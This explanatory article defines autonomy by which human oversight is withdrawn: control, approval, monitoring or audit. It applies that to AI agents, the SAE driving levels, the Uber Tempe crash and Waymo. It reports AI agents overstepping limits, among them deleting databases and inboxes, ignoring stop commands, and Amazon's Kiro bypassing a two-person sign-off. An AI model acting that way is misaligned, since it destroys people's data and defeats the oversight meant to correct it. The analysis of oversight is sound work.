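# Defining AI autonomy by the kind of human oversight withdrawn

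## Four kinds of human oversight and two ways to define autonomy

An autonomous machine acts, to some degree, on its own. People apply the word to cars that steer themselves, weapons that pick out targets, software that screens job applicants, and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending email. They call a machine autonomous in two senses, either because of what it can do without help or because people no longer steer it, approve its actions, watch it, or read the record afterwards. People often reach different answers about the same machine depending on which sense they use, and this has practical consequences because laws, company policies and sales brochures all use the word.

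Human oversight comes in four kinds, and a definition of autonomy can turn on the absence of any of them.

- Control: a person performs or directs the task moment by moment.
- Approval: a person must consent before a given action goes ahead.
- Monitoring: a person watches the system while it acts and is able to intervene in time.
- Audit: a person examines records of what the system did after it has acted.

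### One agent, with the oversight removed step by step

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) keeps an agent's model, tools and working environment constant and varies only what its user does. The agent in its example researches an economics question, where little can go badly wrong. The differences are easier to see in a riskier job. Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its customer database and a command line to remove duplicate records, and the agent misreads an instruction and produces a command that would delete the whole customer table.

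Under control, an employee does the clean-up and the agent only suggests commands. The bad command appears as text, and nothing happens unless the employee runs it.

If the company withdraws control, the agent plans the job and issues the commands itself, but waits for the employee to approve each one. The employee no longer chooses what the agent proposes. The company can still prevent the deletion, provided the employee reads and understands the command.

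Without approval, each command runs as soon as the agent produces it, while the employee watches. Nobody can prevent the first wrong step, and the employee can cut it short only if there is time and the stop button works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents, some of which show how little a watcher may be able to do. In one, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, including backups, in roughly nine seconds. In another, an alignment director at Meta saw an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw start deleting her Gmail inbox. She sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Although she was watching, she was not monitoring in the sense defined above, because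 she had no means of intervening in time.

If monitoring is also withdrawn, the employee starts the job in the evening, goes home, and finds the deletion in the log the next morning. Only repair is left, and some damage can't be repaired. In an example from Wang and colleagues' collection, an agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

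If nobody reads the log either, the company learns of the fault from customers or not at all, and the same bad instruction runs again the next night. The app-building tool Lovable produced an inverted login check that admitted the people it should have blocked. Nothing in the publishing process caught the error. More than 170 apps shipped with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

The four kinds of oversight need not be withdrawn in this order, because each can be kept or dropped separately. A firm can approve every payment but never review its accounts, or let an agent run unattended overnight and read the full log in the morning. Users also mix them as they work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they variously set limits beforehand, follow the run, or check the result, and that they adjust their effort according to risk, trust and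 time pressure. In the interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take over the agent's screen.

The oversight a designer planned may differ from the oversight a user supplies, and a definition of autonomy has to settle which counts. Feng and colleagues count what the designer planned, while Wang and colleagues counted the role people actually held at the moment of failure. When the two differ, the result is nominal oversight, which exists on paper but seldom changes what the system does. For example, Amazon required two people to sign off on production changes, but its coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the sign-off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours.

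### Definitions by oversight and definitions by capability

Under an oversight-based definition, whether a system is autonomous depends on which of the four human functions is absent. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's role. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the department's categories rest mainly on the operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication. Even a technically simple weapon can therefore count as autonomous.

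A capability-based definition classifies a system by what it can do unaided. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) defines an automated system as one that follows rigid rules, and an autonomous system as one that can formulate several courses of action and select one to reach its objective. This definition does not refer to human involvement, so a vessel could meet it even if an officer approved every course of action it selected.

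Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two definitions with a pair of agents. The first can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums without user supervision. The second is more capable and scores well on benchmarks, but it must consult its user before each action. The calculator agent is highly autonomous and the capable agent hardly at all if autonomy is defined by oversight, but the order reverses if it is defined by capability.

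Real agents can produce the same reversal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, although they sent email, ran shell commands and managed files on their own. Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand over to a person, which these agents could not do reliably. An agent that continues with a task beyond its competence therefore gets a lower autonomy rating than one that hands over. This is sensible as a rating of ability, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of danger, because the agent with the lower rating is the more dangerous one.

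People often mix up the two senses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. One remedy is to score both senses separately. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework from ExxonMobil that gives each agent one level for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. They compare it to employment, where a worker may be fully able to do a job and still need a signature first. Capability sets only an upper limit on permission, so a strong system may be tightly restricted while a weaker one gets more freedom within a narrow task. Because of this limit, simple tools that return results when called can receive only the lowest permission level, at which a person must start every run. The unattended calculator agent would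 probably break that rule, even though it only does arithmetic.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The idea of grading machines by the human's role is much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and set out ten ways to divide the work between operator and computer. Later scales, including the standard levels of driving automation, follow the same general plan. The table paraphrases the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, as reprinted in Gawron (2019), *Automation in Aviation*.

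| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting it or not, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | A veto |
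| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Waiting to hear |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Approval is the first safeguard removed. The computer needs it to act at level 5, but at level 6 it acts unless a person notices and vetoes the action in time. At level 7 the person can no longer veto. Levels 8 to 10 gradually remove the computer's duty to inform anyone, and with it much of the material for an audit. However, the scale grades only what the machine does, not what people do in response. If nobody reads a level 7 system's reports, it is in practice a level 10 system. The scale also has no level for a machine that asks before every action but keeps no records.

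The best-known objection comes from Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan. They argued that automation applies to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A system may be automated to a different degree in each, so a single number can be misleading. An email agent might collect and rank every incoming message with no human involvement, draft replies, and wait for permission to send them. This looks like level 5, but the person giving permission sees only the messages that the agent ranked as worth answering, so they cannot object when it fails to answer a message they never saw.

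### Oversight and expected harm

A simple model helps to show what oversight contributes to safety. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. For each action,

expected harm = chance that the action is harmful × chance that nobody stops it × severity.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, and 1% of them would each cause $10,000 of harm. Without human approval, the expected harm is $100,000. If a person must approve every action and catches 90% of the harmful ones, the expected harm falls to $10,000. If the person catches only 10%, it is $90,000. A definition of autonomy based on whether a person must approve each action would put these last two cases in the same class, although the expected harm is nine times as high in one as in the other.

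Actual approvers can fall well between these figures. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, approving 96 of 238 overreaching requests. In the model, that catch rate gives expected harm of about $40,000. A second group of 35 first wrote standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask", which left the decisions to them, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, 148 of their 245 overreaching actions went through, which corresponds to expected harm of about $60,000. Participants reported high control under every design Yan tested.

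These rates do not transfer directly to other settings. Much of the overreach was mild, such as an unrequested phone call to an airport. Overreach also made up more than a third of the actions, and people may well catch a smaller share of bad requests when only one in a hundred is bad. Some of the rule-writing group joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the measured gap between the groups less reliable. Still, the experiment suggests that having a person approve each action does not provide a fixed amount of protection.

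In the model, approval and monitoring affect the middle factor, the chance that nobody stops a harmful action. Capability mostly affects the other two. A better AI model may err less often, while more powerful tools make each error more harmful. The calculator agent is therefore an awkward case for oversight-based definitions. If it does 1,000 sums unattended, gets 1% wrong and each mistake costs a dollar, the expected harm is $10. The expected harm from the powerful agent with the excellent approver is $10,000, a thousand times as much, yet that agent ranks as less autonomous under these definitions.

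Severity also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a property of the action and the tools, regardless of who authorises it. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Making such deletions recoverable would greatly lower the risk without changing the agent's position on a scale of human involvement.

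Audit needs a separate calculation because it happens too late to stop the action it examines. It limits how long a fault repeats. Suppose a fault costs $500 each time and occurs ten times a day, and whoever reads the log spots it immediately. Reading the log daily caps the loss at $5,000, and reading it weekly caps the loss at $35,000. If nobody reads it, the loss grows until someone outside notices. When a fault does all its damage at once, such as by deleting a database, audit doesn't reduce that loss, though it may prevent a recurrence.

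### Tracking risk and resisting gaming

Two tests apply to each of the definitions that follow, whether it concerns a car, a weapon or a hiring tool.

A definition tracks risk if systems in its higher classes pose more expected harm than those in its lower ones. Feng and colleagues describe how this can fail with two agents, one that earns money by itself and one that first needs a simple approval from its user. A safety policy based on unaided success may rate the second agent as safer, but if the user always approves, the risks are similar.

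A definition resists gaming if a developer cannot get a more convenient classification without a matching change in risk. Suppose the developer of the unapproved agent in the model adds an "approve all" button, and every user presses it at the start of the day. If the definition counts that as approval, the agent moves to a lower class even though the expected harm is still $100,000. A higher class can also be convenient, because a company that wants its product to look closely supervised to a regulator may want customers to think it needs no supervision.

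A rule can pass one test and fail the other. Classing agents by how many harmful actions their approvers catch would track risk closely if the measurements were honest. But Yan's approvers, deciding one action at a time, refused a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time and the call to the airport only 12% of the time, so a developer who chose the test actions could report almost any figure between the two.

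## The SAE levels of driving automation

Carmakers, regulators and journalists usually describe automated cars by a level from 0, meaning no automation, to 5, meaning full automation. The levels come from J3016, a voluntary standard that SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first published in 2014. SAE developed the current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and released it that April. SAE has not revised it since, but work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards institute. In September 2026 the British Standards Institution still listed ISO's version (2021) as current and under review.

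SAE International says it avoids the word "autonomous" because some people reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above. It also avoids saying that a driver "has control", because the phrase has too many legal and technical meanings. Up to Level 4, the levels still define automation by human oversight, because each step takes a duty away from the person in the driver's seat.

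### The duty that disappears at each level

SAE divides the work of driving into three parts. The first is steering and speed control. The second is detecting, recognising and responding to things on the road, such as a pedestrian, a stopped lorry or debris. The third is the fallback, which is needed when the system fails or the car leaves its operating conditions, the circumstances its makers designed it for. SAE treats the fallback separately because a system may drive well in normal conditions but be unable to cope when something breaks. The scheme does not cover choosing the destination or the time of travel.

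| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions | Human duty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | None |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Steering or speed control |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | The other of the two |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited | Monitoring |
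| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited | Fallback |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | None |

Level 0 cars can contain a lot of technology. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment and so doesn't change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control doesn't count either, because it holds a set speed without reacting to the vehicle ahead.

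At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front. At Level 2 the system controls both at once. The driver has then given up much of the normal control of the car, but still has to watch for anything the system might miss and act on it immediately. A Level 2 system responds to some events, such as the car in front slowing down, but its makers don't promise that it will recognise every event that needs a response.

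The step from Level 2 to Level 3 removes the person's duty to monitor the driving. The system does all the watching and responding, and the person becomes SAE's "fallback-ready user", who may look away from the road but must be able to take over. SAE illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can hear without having been watching it. Similarly, a Level 3 user must respond to a request to take over, or to a burst tyre that drags the car to one side, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a wing mirror.

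The step from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the human fallback, so the person in the driver's seat becomes a passenger and can go to sleep. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself whenever necessary, which SAE calls achieving a "minimal risk condition". Some Level 3 systems can do this some of the time. In an interview SAE International published in 2021, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of a car that can pull onto the shoulder if there is one but has nowhere to go when it fails on a bridge. Because the system can't guarantee a safe stop, it stays at Level 3.

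Nobody's duties change between Level 4 and Level 5, since the passenger has nothing to do at either level. The only difference is that Level 5 removes the limits on operating conditions. A Level 5 system must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, at any hour and in any weather, wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. It may still pull over in a white-out or a flood. This last step is therefore defined by the system's capability, whereas the earlier steps are defined by the human's role.

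SAE International acknowledges that it combined two separate questions, who does the driving and under what conditions, into one scale "for simplicity". As a result, a higher level doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads may reach only Level 3, although it needs far more ability. The level doesn't determine which system is more dangerous either, since a slow shuttle behind barriers probably poses less expected harm than a Level 2 system at motorway speed. SAE therefore specifies the operating conditions along with the level, so "a Level 4 vehicle" is an incomplete description.

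The SAE levels do not account for approval or audit. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues note in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), a review of criticisms of the levels, that vehicle regulations have been moving towards Level 2 systems that can start a lane change themselves. A Level 2 car can therefore change lanes either unprompted or only after the driver confirms. A system's level also does not depend on whether anyone examines its records after a near miss.

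### A motorway journey at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose someone drives to a motorway, switches on the car's motorway system, and plans to exit 80 kilometres later. Halfway along, a road crew has closed a lane and set out cones that lead traffic across the old lane markings. The system cannot drive through the roadworks at any of the three levels.

At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches the road. When the driver sees the cones, they must take the wheel without waiting for a warning, because the system may not recognise the cones as a problem and may follow the painted lines towards them. Wendling described General Motors' Super Cruise as a Level 2 system that does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, which is why it uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

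At Level 3 the person may have been answering email. The system has to detect that the roadworks lie outside its operating conditions and ask the person to take over, early enough for them to respond. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 300 metres during a ten-second warning, and in that time the person has to look up, work out where the cones lead and take the wheel. Once past the roadworks, they can switch the system on again and go back to their email.

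If the Level 3 user has fallen asleep, the car may have a last-resort function that stops it in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE does not require this function or count it as a fallback. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is itself a hazard.

At Level 4 the person can sleep through the whole episode. The system may ask them to drive through the roadworks, but safety does not depend on their response. If they don't respond, the car pulls onto the shoulder and waits, and it does the same at the end of the motorway if nobody takes over. The passenger may be very late as a result. A Level 4 system doesn't necessarily handle more of the road than a Level 3 system, and it might handle less and stop more often.

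The two kinds of stop can differ only slightly. SAE allows a Level 4 system to reach its minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path, depending on the failure and the surroundings. To the driver behind, this could look the same as the stop a Level 3 car makes as a last resort when its user stays asleep.

### Manufacturers assign the level

The manufacturer decides what level a system has. SAE International explains that no complete set of tests could establish the level conclusively, so the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do and what it expects of the user. Poor performance by the system or the user does not automatically change the level. A system designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it encounters a road it can't manage. Similarly, a Level 3 user who falls asleep still officially has the role of being ready to take over.

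The same rule can fail to reflect oversight that does exist. When a company tests a Level 4 system with a trained driver watching the road and ready to brake, SAE still classes it as Level 4. Removing the driver could raise the expected harm considerably without changing the level.

A level also applies to a particular feature of the car, not to the whole car. One vehicle might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner can also drive it at Level 0 with everything switched off. Under SAE International's definitions, the level at any moment depends on the feature in use. The person in the driver's seat may therefore be a driver, a standby and a passenger within a single trip, and has to know which role applies when.

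The design assigns these roles, but people may not perform them. According to Wendling, Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, used to check for the driver's hands with a sensor in the steering wheel. Drivers could defeat this check by hanging a weight on the wheel, and some then left their seats. Autopilot remained a Level 2 system even when these drivers did not provide the oversight that defines Level 2.

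Manufacturers can also game levels that are assigned by design intent. SAE derives the human's role from the system's design and the manufacturer's instructions to the user. Suppose a company builds a motorway system for Level 3 but sells it with an instruction to watch the road at all times. The system then fits the description of Level 2. The driver's supervision may make it safer, but if drivers ignore the instruction, the company has obtained a lower level without reducing the risk.

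Wendling said companies are deterred from exaggerating their level of automation because one that sold a Level 2 system as Level 3 would face serious liability, and its competitors would probably expose it. Neither deterrent does much to stop a company from understating its level, since a Level 2 label keeps the driver responsible for watching the road. This has led to disputes over Level 2 labels.

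### Remote driving and remote assistance

When nobody is at the wheel, a person in an operations centre may still drive or assist the vehicle. The 2021 edition introduced terms for what that person does, and Wendling called the question one of the hardest the committee faced. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, while a person giving remote assistance supplies information or advice and the system does all the driving.

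Wendling gives the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. She said the vehicle is Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. Under SAE's text, a vehicle also remains at Level 4 if a remote assistant provides a new path around an unannounced construction site and the vehicle follows it by itself.

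The SAE standard, however, allows a human to drive a driverless vehicle temporarily when it has briefly left its operating conditions. In another of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard. Remote driving evidently doesn't determine the level by itself. A vehicle drops to Level 3 if it relies on a person for the fallback, even occasionally. A vehicle that has already stopped safely behind a double-parked car arguably isn't relying on anyone for the fallback, so Wendling's first case seems open to dispute.

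A vehicle with nobody inside can qualify as Level 3 if a remote person is on standby and able to respond to its requests and notice obvious failures. Someone in the driver's seat can feel a burst tyre pull the car sideways, but a remote person has to learn of it through sensors and a wireless link. An empty Level 3 vehicle may have more human oversight than a Level 4 car with someone asleep behind the wheel, although most people looking at the two would guess the opposite.

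At Level 4, remote assistance can amount to approval. In another of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant examines the camera images, identifies the object as an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. If the bag is actually full of bricks, the assistant's mistake could cause a crash. The vehicle's level does not depend on how careful its assistants are or how often it needs them, although a vehicle that needs help every few minutes depends on people more than one that needs it once a month.

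### Criticisms of the levels

SAE International says that the level numbers name different divisions of work and don't indicate merit or sophistication, though many people assume a higher number means a better car. SAE also doesn't consider a system unsafe because it falls short of Level 4, so by SAE's own account the levels aren't meant to track risk.

The numbering still makes it easy to read the levels as a ranking. Some suppliers advertise "Level 2+", although Wendling was emphatic that no such level exists. Kim and colleagues also cite a finding that four out of ten cars on the market had Level 2 functions with "pilot" in the name. In another survey they cite, taken before the first car with a Level 3 system went on sale in Europe, 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The confusion was widespread, but the survey doesn't show how much of it came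 from the levels and how much from brand names and news coverage.

Kim and colleagues' own evidence comes mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts, along with a small sample of advertisements and owner's manuals. They found that in the manuals for a range of Level 2 systems, including Autopilot and Super Cruise, manufacturers used product names and left out the levels. Drivers are therefore likely to encounter the levels in advertising and the news, where a high number is a selling point, rather than in the manual that explains what they have to do.

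Specialists also confuse the terms. Kim and colleagues class lane keeping assistance as Level 1, but SAE excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. They seem to mean lane centring, which steers continuously and is Level 1. The mix-up supports their complaint that the terms are hard to apply.

A different objection to Level 3 is that it lets people stop paying attention and then relies on them to take over. Kim and colleagues cite Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) on how poorly Level 3 reflects the driver's actual authority and involvement. Wendling accepted part of the concern. She said a system cannot sensibly hand over in the middle of an emergency, so a Level 3 system has to deal with anything urgent itself before handing over to the human. German law already requires this.

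That addresses the worry about sudden emergencies, but the fallback still depends on someone who may be asleep or absorbed in a film. A system can be Level 3 whether its users miss one request to take over in a hundred or one in five, just as a rule requiring approval covers both careful and careless approvers.

Wendling's general reply to critics is that J3016 is a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and coherent, and that people could not even have these arguments without the vocabulary it gave them. Kim and colleagues propose describing a system's abilities and operating conditions separately from the human's role, and giving the public a few named modes, such as "supervised automation", instead of numbers. But they concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise, which partly supports her view. In one study they cite, researchers tried to find better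 names for the levels but could not settle on any for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

The reply is weaker as a defence of letting manufacturers assign their own levels. A convention can do without a test if little depends on the classification, but SAE lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among the purposes of J3016. Once a law attaches duties to a level, a manufacturer that chooses its level also chooses its duties, and a regulator who doubts the choice has no SAE test to check it against. Britain has written its own statutory test for self-driving vehicles.

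## Supervised and driverless cars on the road: Tesla, Uber and Waymo

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can steer through city streets, stop at traffic lights and follow a route to an address. Tesla classes it as Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road throughout. In letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020, the company's lawyers said the city-driving feature was Level 2 and that they expected the finished version to stay at that level.

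Companies need a permit from California to test vehicles at Level 3 or above on public roads, but not to offer driver assistance. Because Tesla's system was classified as driver assistance, the company could release unfinished software to its customers, who did the monitoring that a permit holder's trained test drivers would have done.

### Crash reports by level

The level also affects which crashes a company must report. As Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines*, California has since 2014 required companies that test Level 4 vehicles to report any crash that causes an injury or any property damage. Since 2021 a federal order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has covered every level above Level 1, including Tesla's Level 2 cars. Under the order, companies must report a Level 2 crash only if it is fairly serious, for example because an airbag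 opened or somebody went to hospital. Companies running Level 4 vehicles had to report practically any physical contact until June 2025, when the agency introduced a damage threshold.

As a result, many of the reported Level 4 crashes are minor. Teoh and colleagues, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read the reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person might have told the police about only 22% of them. The reporting rule is part of the reason driverless cars have far more reported crashes than supervised ones, so the counts alone are a misleading guide to which crash more often. Companies also don't have to report their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate unless the company volunteers the distance.

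### Tesla's marketing in California

Tesla described its software differently to customers. From May 2021 its website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then or in December 2025. The DMV filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025.

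Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) mocks this as a plea for a time limit on misleading the public. The argument is relevant to whether the DMV acted fairly, but not to whether buyers misunderstood what they were buying. The judge sided with the DMV and, Electrek reports, found that Tesla had followed an old but illegal sales practice by deliberately choosing vague names to deceive buyers.

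The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the Autopilot name before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then dropped the Autopilot marketing too, and avoided the suspension in February 2026.

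The DMV's case depended on the cars needing supervision, as Tesla had told it they did. It did not accuse Tesla of choosing the wrong level. Tesla had described the system more ambitiously to buyers than to the DMV, which made it bring the description for buyers into line. The new names didn't change how the software drives. They may have made some drivers more attentive, which would reduce the risk, but Tesla did not have to show this to end the case.

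### Tesla's robotaxis and their monitors

Tesla's taxi service, which is meant to run without a driver, opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in each car as a safety monitor. Chief executive Elon Musk announced the removal of the in-car monitors in January 2026, but the change seems to have taken much longer. Outsiders had to infer from sightings whether anyone was supervising the cars. Seven months after the announcement, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) that data from the founder of RobotaxiTracker, a website that follows the cars, suggested the Austin service had at last become fully driverless. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, was similarly tentative.

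On 3 September 2026 Tesla announced that its Robotaxi fleet had passed one million miles without in-car monitors, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). This mileage measures how much oversight Tesla has withdrawn, but judging whether the withdrawal was safe also requires crash data. By the benchmark Waymo uses for its own taxis in Austin, human drivers there have about three injury crashes per million miles, and a crash with a serious injury only about once in six million miles. Even a perfect record on serious injuries over one million miles would therefore be very little evidence of safety.

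### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the system to do all the driving on a mapped route. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and was told to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. Teoh and colleagues class the car as a Level 4 development vehicle, and under SAE's rules the operator's presence did not lower its level.

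The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used video from a camera facing the operator to work out where she had been looking. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the 39 minutes she spent on public roads that evening. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap.

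In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. She looked down for the last time six seconds before impact, looked up with about a second left, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators log events, but the tablet's data showed no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

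The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions. It was also not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path correctly. It identified an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if that would only lessen the impact.

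Uber had also removed two other safeguards. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation favoured Volvo by assuming that the sensors worked ideally, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

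The other safeguard was a second operator. Until autumn 2017 Uber put two operators in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, arguing that a new tablet had made recording easy enough. The change also let Uber run more cars.

Uber had both monitoring and audit, but they were largely nominal. It could have discovered the problem by auditing video from the operator-facing cameras, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at it. When they did, they found violations, and between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times under automation, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months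 before the crash.

The NTSB named the Uber employee's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. It cited experiments and accident studies from industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation, including work by Davies and Parasuraman (1982) showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The investigators had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) raises the same concern about the Level 2 systems now on sale, because supervising them is monotonous and many drivers trust them too much.

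The figures from Tempe give a rough idea of how unreliable such supervision can be. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment while the car was moving, there would have been about a one in three chance that the operator, whose main job was to watch the road, was looking down. This isn't the chance of a crash, because she would have looked up in time for some hazards.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to address complacency. Prosecutors in Arizona had said earlier in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety for autonomous vehicles, responded to the findings that the company had made significant improvements and remained committed to making the programme safer. By then Uber had restored the second operator,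 left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and limited tests to 25 miles an hour. It had also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. These changes would have reduced the expected harm, but neither they nor the earlier decisions to switch off the braking and remove the second operator changed the car's level.

### Waymo's crash record

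Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the latest peer-reviewed study to compare their overall crash rates with human drivers' rates. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven crash types. Waymo has since applied much the same method to the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares the crashes it must report to the federal government with an estimate, based on police records, of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

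By this measure, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The reduction in injury crashes varied by crash type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
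| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
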